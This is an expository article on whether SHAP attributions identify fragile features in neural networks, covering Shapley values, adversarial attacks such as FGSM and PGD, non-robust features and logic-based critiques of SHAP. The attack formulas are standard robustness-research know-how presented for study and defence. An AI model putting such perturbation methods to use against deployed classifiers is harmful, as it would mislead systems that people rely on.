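# Using SHAP values to find fragile features in neural networks

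## What SHAP values are and what makes a feature fragile

SHAP values divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Each input, such as a patient's blood pressure or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph, is called a feature. If a model predicts a high risk of stroke, the SHAP values show how much of that prediction to attribute to the patient's blood pressure, how much to age, and so on. SHAP is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the underlying rule in 1953 as a fair way for a group to split what they earn together.

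A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, and training sets the weights, often millions of them, that connect those units. Nobody can tell from the weights why the network produced a particular output, so engineers use SHAP values to see which inputs mattered. A SHAP value measures how much a feature contributed to a prediction the model has already made, whereas fragility concerns how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed. Some engineers conflate the two and treat the features with the largest SHAP values as weak points, where a faulty sensor or an attacker could easily change the prediction.

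### Sharing a payoff among players

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a payoff function $v$. For each subset $S$ of the players (a coalition), $v(S)$ is the amount those players can earn by themselves, and the empty coalition earns nothing. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, describes Shapley's problem as dividing the earnings of the whole group fairly and uniquely, given what every coalition could earn. Shapley's answer pays player $i$ the amount

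$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the player's marginal contribution, meaning the extra payoff when $i$ joins coalition $S$. The weights can be explained by supposing that the players enter a room one at a time, with all $n!$ orders equally likely. The members of $S$ can enter before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and everyone else can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are in the room when $i$ enters, and the Shapley value is $i$'s average marginal contribution over all orders.

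Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that gave SHAP its name, use a game small enough to work through by hand. Three men take a quiz and win as many dollars as the best score any of them achieves. A gets 5 questions right, B gets 4 and C gets none, so together they win 5 dollars. There are six orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
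|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **0** |

The subset formula gives the same result. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two, so A's share is (1/3)·5 + (1/6)·1 + (1/6)·5 + (1/3)·1 = 3. B gets 2 dollars even though the group would have won the same 5 dollars without him, because he adds to the winnings in the three orders where he arrives before A. A player's Shapley value can therefore differ from the loss the full group would suffer if that player left.

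Shapley derived the rule from four requirements. Efficiency means that the shares add up to $v(N)$. Symmetry means that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share. A null player, who adds nothing to any coalition, receives nothing. Additivity means that when the same players play two games, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two. Exactly one rule meets all four requirements. Serrano regards additivity as the least compelling on grounds of fairness, because it mostly keeps the mathematics simple. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the same rule follows from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions, without additivity or the null-player requirement.

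Marginal contributions can have little to do with size. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament has 100 seats and passes laws with 51 votes. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. Any two of the three largest parties can form a majority, and the single-seat parties never change the outcome. The Shapley value therefore gives each of the three largest parties a third of the power, including the one with 5 seats.

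### Features as players

To apply the rule to a model, we have to decide who the players are and what each coalition's payoff is. In 2001, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin treated the predictors of a linear regression as the players and retrained the model on every subset of them. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits the idea of using Shapley values for single predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Their players are the feature values of one input. A coalition's payoff is the model's expected prediction when only those values are known, minus its expected prediction when no values are known.

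Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to repair a fault in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and watched for a change. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", the result is still certain to be 1 when either value is hidden, so those methods would give neither value any importance. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead consider every subset of the features. If both values are unknown and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the result is 1 with probability 3/4. Learning that either value is 1 raises this probability to 1. The value learned first therefore adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each value 1/8. Together these shares account for the whole rise from 3/4 to 1.

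A 2016 forerunner of the SHAP paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, used the name "expectation Shapley" values. Lundberg and Lee replaced it with SHAP the next year and set out the general form. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, the payoff of a coalition $S$ of features is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\big]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)],$$

where $z$ is a random input and $z_S=x_S$ means that its features in $S$ have the values they have in $x$. (Lundberg and Lee leave the second term out of the payoff and carry it separately as a base value. The shares come out the same.) By efficiency,

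$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i,\qquad \phi_0=\mathbb{E}[f(z)].$$

Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 0.30 and it predicts 0.72 for one patient. SHAP values of +0.25 for blood pressure, +0.20 for age and −0.03 for exercise would account for the difference of 0.42 exactly.

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the features outside $S$ need substitute values. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) describes the common practice, which is to take background data, overwrite the features in $S$ with the values from $x$, run the model on the resulting rows and average the outputs. This treats the missing features as independent of the known ones. A conditional version instead fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones.

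Lundberg and Lee also carried over the uniqueness result. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy requires the sum to match the model's output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition.

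That theorem assumes a fixed payoff function, so two analysts with different background data can get different SHAP values for the same prediction, and both sets will have every one of the properties. None of the properties concerns a small change to a feature's value. Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They asked 52 people to divide the winnings in the quiz game, among other tests, and the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with competing explanation methods. This is decent evidence that SHAP matches ordinary ideas about credit, but the participants were dividing money already won, and nobody asked them what would happen if one man's score dropped by a point.

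### From one prediction to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one feature of one input, which makes it a local explanation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) contrasts such individualized values with global ones, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The usual global score for feature $i$ is its mean absolute SHAP value over $m$ inputs:

$$I_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|.$$

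Without the absolute value, a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half could average out to zero. However, the resulting ranking doesn't show direction, and it hides rare effects. For example, if one feature has a SHAP value of 0.02 for each of 100 patients, its global score is 0.02. If another has a value of 1.0 for one patient and 0 for the other 99, its score is 0.01. The second feature ranks lower even though it dominates one patient's prediction, which may be the one that matters when looking for weak points.

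In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) examined individual SHAP values for a similar reason. They worked with ensembles of decision trees, for which exact SHAP values are quick to compute. In a study of 14,407 people with 79 recorded features, they combined many local explanations and found rare risk factors for death that had large effects. They also used SHAP, with data on 147,000 hospital procedures, to find which features were making a hospital's model of procedure length perform worse over time.

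SHAP is still typically used to check a model's inputs in this way and to monitor deployed models, but security researchers use it too. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer and trained a second network to recognise tampered images from the pattern of those values. Their detector had an AUC of about 97%, the chance that it rates a random tampered image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Because the SHAP values were for internal neurons, the result does not identify which pixels were fragile.

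### Four ways to measure fragility

A feature is fragile when a change that is small on a stated scale alters the prediction substantially or flips it to another class. The scale has to be stated because a change of 1 is far larger for a weight in tonnes than for one in grams. Digital images have a natural scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that they often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. For a table of ages, incomes and blood tests, an analyst has to choose the scale, such as each feature's standard deviation.

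Even with the scale settled, "small change, large effect" can mean at least four things. Consider a model that scores loan applicants by

$$f(x)=3x_{\text{income}}+x_{\text{tenure}}-2x_{\text{debt}}$$

and approves anyone with a score above zero. Tenure is the number of years at the current address, and all three features are in standard deviations. Five approved applicants have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0.

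The simplest measure is the slope of the output, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses it to measure a feature's relative importance, since it is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Here the slopes are 3, 1 and 2.

A second measure is the smallest change to one feature that flips the prediction:

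$$d_i(x)=\min\{|t| : \text{class}(x+t\,e_i)\neq\text{class}(x)\},$$

where $e_i$ is the direction in which only feature $i$ changes. This distance depends on how close the applicant already is to rejection. For the applicant with a score of 0.9, it takes a fall in income of 0.3 standard deviations, a fall in tenure of 0.9 or a rise in debt of 0.45.

The flip rate applies the same idea to a set of inputs. It is the share of inputs whose predicted class can change when the feature moves by up to a budget $\varepsilon$ in either direction. With a budget of 0.2, changing income can lower a score by 0.6, enough to reject three of the five applicants. Trying random changes within the budget instead of the worst one would give a lower rate for the same model, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the change was chosen.

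Finally, a feature may be harmless alone and still belong to a small joint perturbation that flips the prediction. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, changing any single feature is not enough to reject the applicant whose score is 0.9. Changing income and debt together can lower that score by 1.0, which is enough without changing tenure.

| Measure | Income | Tenure | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | 1 | 2 |
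| Smallest flip, score 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Flip rate, budget 0.2 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| In the smallest joint flip, score 0.9 | yes | no | yes |

The measures agree on the order here because the model is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slopes can change as the inputs change. A score of $1-50\max(0,x-0.1)$ has a slope of zero at $x=0$ but falls to zero at $x=0.12$. A score of $1-\min(0.5,10x)$ has a slope of 10 in size at the same point but never reaches zero. Networks with rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, contain many such changes in slope. Ranking features by slope and ranking them by flip rate can therefore give different lists, both correct. For someone worried about a single bad sensor, the smallest flip and the flip rate are more relevant than the slope. The joint measure is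 needed when an attacker can change every input.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Research on joint perturbations grew out of a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that image classifiers fail on pictures that look identical to ones they classify correctly. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Given an input $x$ with correct class $c$, an attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, with size within a budget $\varepsilon$, that makes the model assign $x+\delta$ to a class other than $c$.

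A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning the list of changes into one number. Fidel and colleagues list the three norms that most attacks use. The $L_0$ norm counts how many features changed. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one feature. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an $L_0$ size of 784, an $L_2$ size of 0.28 and an $L_\infty$ size of 0.01. Turning a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) gives a size of 1 under all three norms. The choice of norm therefore determines which of these two perturbations counts as small, and which kind of fragility an attack can reveal.

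Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why many tiny changes can have a large effect. If the model multiplies the inputs by weights $w$ and adds up the results, a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by $w^{\top}\eta$. An attacker who can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ increases the output most by moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ features and an average weight of size $m$, the output then moves by $\varepsilon mn$. For example, with 1,000 features, an average weight of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, each feature contributes about 0.001, so none is fragile when measured alone, but together they change the output by 1.

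They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which is large when the model with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ lists its slope with respect to each feature. Each feature moves one step of size $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. These networks date from 2014, and the step was large, although people could still read the digits.

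Random noise usually changes a model's output far less than a chosen perturbation of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, because the positive and negative contributions cancel on average. A model can therefore appear robust when tested with random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation of the same size.

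FGSM takes a single step and trusts the slope at the starting point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was built for speed and does not produce the smallest perturbation that works, so it gives only a rough idea of the distance to a flip. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and measures the slope afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test. Its update is

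$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves any point that has strayed outside the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this last operation just clips each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The aim is to approximate the worst case, $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$.

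PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different places but reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. A failed PGD attack is therefore reasonable evidence, though not proof, that a model is robust to attacks that follow the slope of the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

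In the same experiments, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed, on balance, against the slope at the original input. Perturbations matched the slope less closely as the budget increased. Slopes at $x$ are therefore a poor measure of fragility under a larger joint attack, because they don't reliably show which features the attack will change or in which direction.

FGSM moves every feature with a nonzero slope by the full $\varepsilon$. This usually includes nearly all features, so whether the attack changes a feature doesn't help identify the fragile ones. It becomes informative when the attacker may change only a few features (an $L_0$ limit), or when an analyst searches for the smallest set of features that can be changed to flip the prediction. There may be more than one such set, because two features that carry the same information can replace each other, so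 different searches may return different features.

### Non-robust features

So far a feature has been one input to the model. Research on adversarial examples also uses the word in a broader sense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. They scale each function to have mean zero and variance one, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it goes along with the label on average:

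$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot g(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if this remains true after an adversary has done its worst to each input within an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. Suppose the average of $y\cdot g(x)$ is 0.3 and an allowed perturbation can always lower $y\cdot g(x)$ by 0.5. The average under attack is then −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. If the average had been 0.8 and the largest reduction 0.1, the average under attack would have been at least 0.7 and the feature would have stayed useful.

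Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust, so Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks learn non-robust features because they are predictive. They report that networks trained only on non-robust features still classify ordinary test images well. On this account, many adversarial examples come from real regularities in the data that a small perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues also admit that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them, since one could in principle build a "non-robust feature" by adding a useless fragile pattern to a robust feature.

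The difference between the two senses of "feature" matters for SHAP. A non-robust feature in an image is typically a faint pattern across many pixels, and pixel-level SHAP values split the credit for it among all of them, so each pixel's share may be tiny. A fragile input also need not point to a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Retraining the network might remove such a blind spot, but the network would probably learn a regularity in the data again.

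### Fragile explanations

A feature's effect on the prediction can be fragile, and so can the explanation of the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if someone can make a visually indistinguishable copy of an image that keeps the same predicted label and receives a substantially different explanation. Their attack looks for

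$$\max_{\delta}\;D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\text{ and the same predicted class},$$

where $I$ is the list of importance scores and $D$ measures how far two lists differ, for example by how much importance the original top features have lost. They tested it on 512 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as well as on CIFAR-10. Small perturbations produced dramatically different explanations while the label stayed the same. In their medical illustration, a model rightly calls two nearly identical tissue images malignant, and the explanations point to different places for a biopsy.

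Conversely, a decision can be fragile even when its explanation is stable. In the loan model, the slopes have magnitudes 3, 1 and 2 for every applicant, so an explanation based on slopes never changes. Yet the applicant with a score of 0.1 loses the loan if income falls by slightly more than 0.03 standard deviations.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested explanations based on slopes, a refinement called integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. They did not test SHAP, but Lundberg and Lee show that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. That is reason enough to check whether the SHAP ranking for one input also holds for similar inputs before using it to choose which features to protect.

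## Why a large SHAP value need not mark a sensitive feature

A SHAP ranking can be stable across similar inputs and still not identify the features to which the output is most sensitive. SHAP ranks features by their contribution to the output, whereas sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature moves by a stated amount from its current value. The two quantities are closely related in a linear model but can be unrelated in a neural network, as models small enough to work through by hand demonstrate.

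### A linear model and the choice of scale

Take the model $f=3a+b$, which accepts an input when its output is above 1. Both features average 0 in the background data, and the input has $a=0.1$ and $b=2$, so the output is 2.3. Suppose missing features are filled in independently of the known ones. Learning the value of feature $i$ then shifts the expected output by the same amount whichever other features are already known, so the SHAP value is simply

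$$\phi_i=w_i\,\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i]\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's slope. This gives 0.3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, and an analyst who ranks by SHAP value would put $b$ first.

The output has to fall by 1.3 to reach the threshold. The slope of $a$ is 3, so $a$ only has to fall by about 0.43, whereas $b$ has to fall by 1.3. In raw units, $a$ is therefore the more fragile feature, although its SHAP value is less than a sixth of $b$'s.

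Now suppose $a$ has a standard deviation of 0.05 and $b$ has a standard deviation of 1. The same two changes amount to 8.7 standard deviations for $a$ and 1.3 for $b$, which reverses the conclusion.

| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 0.3 | 2 |
| Slope | 3 | 1 |
| Smallest flip, raw units | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Smallest flip, standard deviations | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Either verdict can be right, depending on what might change the inputs. Ordinary variation will almost never move $a$ by 8.7 standard deviations, so someone worried about natural noise should watch $b$. An attacker who can add 0.5 to any reading would choose $a$, regardless of how much it usually varies.

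The SHAP ranking matches the ranking by sensitivity per standard deviation partly by luck, since both features happen to lie two standard deviations above their means. If $a$ were at its mean, its SHAP value would be zero, but its slope would still be 3. Averaging over many inputs removes this dependence on where a single input lies. In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is $|w_i|$ times its average distance from its mean, so it measures the slope scaled by the feature's spread. The global SHAP ranking of a linear model therefore ranks features by sensitivity, as long as the changes that matter are proportional to each feature's ordinary spread.

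### A saturated unit

That result depends on the slopes being the same everywhere. Consider a model with one rectified linear unit, where $\text{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$:

$$f=1-\text{ReLU}(1-a)+0.5\,b.$$

The part that depends on $a$ rises until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Engineers call this saturation. Let the baseline be $a=b=0$, where the output is 0, and the input be $a=3$ and $b=0.4$, where the output is 1.2. The SHAP values are 1 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$.

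The slope of $a$ at this input is zero. If the model accepts anything above 1.1, $a$ has to fall by 2.1 to reach the threshold, and the first 2 units have no effect. A fall of 0.2 in $b$ is enough. So $a$ has five times the SHAP value of $b$ but has to change about ten times as much to reach the threshold.

SHAP assigns credit correctly here, because $a$ did produce most of the output. An explanation based on slopes would give $a$ no credit, so it would be a worse explanation of why the model accepted this input. Similarly, when a confident classifier gives a class a probability of 0.999, the features behind that probability can have large SHAP values even though small changes to them barely affect it.

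### A zero for the only feature that matters

In the saturated model both features could still flip the prediction. A slightly larger network gives a SHAP value of zero to the only feature that can change the output on its own:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(a)+2\,\text{ReLU}(b-a)+2\,\text{ReLU}(c-a).$$

The background data are the eight inputs in which each feature is 0 or 1, equally weighted, and the input to explain is $(1,0,0)$. Whenever $a=1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ and $c$ are. When $a=0$, the output is $2b+2c$, which is 0, 2, 2 or 4. Averaging over the background inputs that agree with the known features gives the expected output for every coalition:

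| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 1 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.5 |
| All | 1 |

When $a$ joins the empty coalition, the expected output falls by 0.5. When $a$ joins $b$ alone or $c$ alone, nothing changes, and when it joins both, the expected output rises by 0.5. The fall and the rise each have a weight of 1/3, so they cancel and the SHAP value of $a$ is 0. Feature $b$ lowers the expected output by 0.5 when it joins the empty coalition (weight 1/3) or $c$ alone (weight 1/6), and it changes nothing when it joins a coalition that contains $a$. Its SHAP value is $-1/6-1/12=-0.25$. By symmetry, $c$ has the same value. The three values sum to −0.5, which equals the output of 1 minus the average of 1.5, as efficiency requires.

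Setting $a$ to 0 in the input changes the output from 1 to 0, but setting $b$, $c$, or both to 1 leaves it at 1. An engineer who protected the features with the largest SHAP values would protect $b$ and $c$ and leave $a$ unprotected.

All of $b$'s SHAP value comes from coalitions without $a$, where $a$ might have been 0. In the actual input, $a$ is 1 and $b$ makes no difference. In general, SHAP values can mislead about fragility because they average over inputs in which background values have replaced the other features, whereas a fault or an attack starts from the input the model actually received.

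### Logical relevance and adversarial examples

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argued from cases like this that SHAP can give provably misleading information about which features matter. Their standard of what matters comes from logic. An abductive explanation, as Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines it, is a set $S$ of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class for the actual input $x$, then

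$$z_S=x_S\;\Rightarrow\;f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z,$$

and no feature can be dropped from $S$ without losing the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is the counterpart for changing the prediction: a set of features such that changing only those features can produce a different class, again with none to spare. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and otherwise irrelevant. For the network with features $a$, $b$ and $c$, if inputs are limited to 0 and 1 and each output value counts as a separate prediction, the only abductive explanation is $\{a\}$. Features $b$ and $c$ are irrelevant.

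Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) connected this idea to adversarial attacks in a follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (explainable AI). They call an adversarial example minimal if modifying only some of its altered features would not have changed the model's prediction, and prove that a feature appears in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant.

Suppose feature $j$ belongs to a minimal set $Y$ of features whose change flips the prediction. Changing only the rest of $Y$ cannot flip it, so fixing $j$ together with everything outside $Y$ guarantees the prediction. If we then remove features from this fixed set until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee, the remaining set must still contain $j$, because fixing only features outside $Y$ would allow the flip. So $j$ belongs to an abductive explanation. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

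An irrelevant feature can have a larger SHAP value than a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva give a family of classifiers with two binary features. One of them outputs 3 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs 0 if the second is 0 and 4 if the second is 1. For the input $(1,1)$, only the first feature is relevant, since the prediction is 3 if and only if that feature is 1. The average output over the four possible inputs is 2.5. Fixing only the first feature at 1 raises the expected output to 3, and fixing only the second at 1 raises it to 3.5. The first feature therefore adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and −0.5 if it is fixed second, which average to a SHAP value of 0. The irrelevant second feature has a SHAP value of 0.5.

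Irrelevant features also received larger absolute SHAP values than relevant ones in previously published models. One is a medical decision tree with nine features, including age, vomiting and neck stiffness. For 151 of its 768 possible inputs (19.7%), at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than at least one relevant feature. The same was true for about 17% of inputs to a second tree, which classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

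For one patient in the medical tree, petechiae (small spots on the skin) were irrelevant but had a SHAP value of −0.14, while vomiting was relevant but had a value of 0.04. For another patient, the zone where the patient lived was relevant but had a SHAP value of exactly 0. The abductive explanations that Huang and Marques-Silva list for that patient imply that zone is part of a minimal flip together with petechiae, neck stiffness and vomiting.

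These percentages may overstate the problem. An input counts if any irrelevant feature outranks any relevant one, even if the top features are all relevant. The calculations also treat every combination of feature values as equally likely, including combinations that no real patient would have.

Relevance is also a much looser notion than fragility, because the theorem allows a changed feature to take any value. In the linear model $3a+b$, a large enough fall in either feature flips the prediction, so both are relevant. The theorem does not distinguish $a$, which must fall by 0.43, from $b$, which must fall by 1.3. Finding that a feature is irrelevant is more informative, because an attacker never needs to change it.

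### The argument over the counterexamples

One defense of SHAP is that the counterexamples are artificial. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that the first of them came from listing every possible function of a few features, a method that can't be extended to large models. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory, and that the published trees show the problem outside constructed cases. Their first point holds against the claim that SHAP values always reflect influence. But an engineer with a trained network needs to know how often the ranking fails, and rates for small trees and diagrams are weak evidence about that. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that computing exact SHAP values is infeasible for the complex classifiers used in many applications.

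A more serious objection is that many of the examples treat class labels as numbers. If the outputs 0, 3 and 4 are only names for classes, their average is meaningless. Renaming class 4 as class 1 in the two-feature classifier changes the SHAP values from 0 and 0.5 to 1.125 and 0.125, which reverses the ranking without changing any decision. Neural classifiers usually produce a score or probability for each class, and analysts compute SHAP values for one of those outputs.

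The objection doesn't apply to models that predict a quantity. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that there are arbitrarily many counterexamples among classifiers with binary features and outputs, and that the failures also occur in regression models. They occur even when the regression model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Such a limit does not help because dividing a model's output by 100 makes every slope 100 times smaller but also divides every SHAP value by 100, so the ranking of the features stays the same.

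Real inputs are often continuous, which softens the result for the network with features $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the background data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output becomes 7/6. For the input $(1,0,0)$, the SHAP value of $a$ is then 1/6 instead of zero, and those of $b$ and $c$ are each −1/6. However, $b$ and $c$ still score as high as $a$ in absolute size, even though moving either or both of them anywhere between 0 and 1 still has no effect on the output.

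Huang and Marques-Silva reject the view that SHAP and logical relevance may measure different things and so need not agree. They point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised a contribution of zero for any feature without influence on the prediction. That promise holds if "influence" means adding something to at least one coalition, as $b$ does when $a$ is unknown, but it fails if the word means, as most readers would assume, that changing the feature could matter for this input. The dispute hardly needs settling to find fragile features, because both sides accept that a SHAP value can be large where no change to the feature alone would alter the prediction.

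In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) later attributed the problem to the payoff function, not to Shapley's rule. They replace the model's output with a yes-or-no test of whether the output is still similar to the original. For a classifier, similar means that the class is the same, and for a regression model, that the output has changed by no more than a chosen amount. With this test, the class names no longer affect the SHAP scores.

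One payoff of this kind is 1 if fixing the coalition's features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a coalition never raises the payoff from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is exactly zero, while every relevant feature has a positive value. In the network with binary features $a$, $b$ and $c$, $a$ gets 1 and the others get 0.

Létoffé and colleagues report that their new definition avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases, but it does not measure sensitivity. In the linear model $3a+b$, with no limit on how far a feature can move, only fixing both features guarantees the prediction, so each gets a score of 1/2 regardless of its slope. To measure sensitivity to small changes, the payoff must limit how far features can move, as it does in scores based on which features must stay fixed to rule out adversarial examples within a given distance.

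### What no one can infer from SHAP values alone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions, an analyst cannot recognise such counterexamples from a neural network's SHAP values. They were concerned about conclusions that people already draw. For example, in a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival.

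The theorems cover any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to $f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is the efficiency requirement. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature $j$ gets the attribution it would get if the model were $f_j$ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both have these properties. Integrated gradients averages the model's slope with respect to a feature along the straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature.

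Suppose an analyst sees the attributions for one input and has to decide how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$. The options might be that the output stays flat or that it rises. The analyst can use any rule, including one that involves flipping a coin. Let $p_{\text{flat}}$ be the rule's lowest chance of a correct verdict over all the flat models in some class, and let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be its lowest chance over all the rising ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

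$$p_{\text{flat}}+p_{\text{rise}}\le 1.$$

Flipping a fair coin gives the correct answer with probability 1/2, whichever of the two behaviours the model has. Always answering "rises" is correct with probability 1 if the model has that behaviour and 0 if it has the other. No rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than these two methods, and the same is true for any other pair of behaviours the analyst might want to tell apart.

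The theorem requires some of the background data to lie more than $\delta$ from the feature's current value. It also requires the model class to contain models that behave in any chosen way within $\delta$ of that value and are piecewise linear farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second requirement because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

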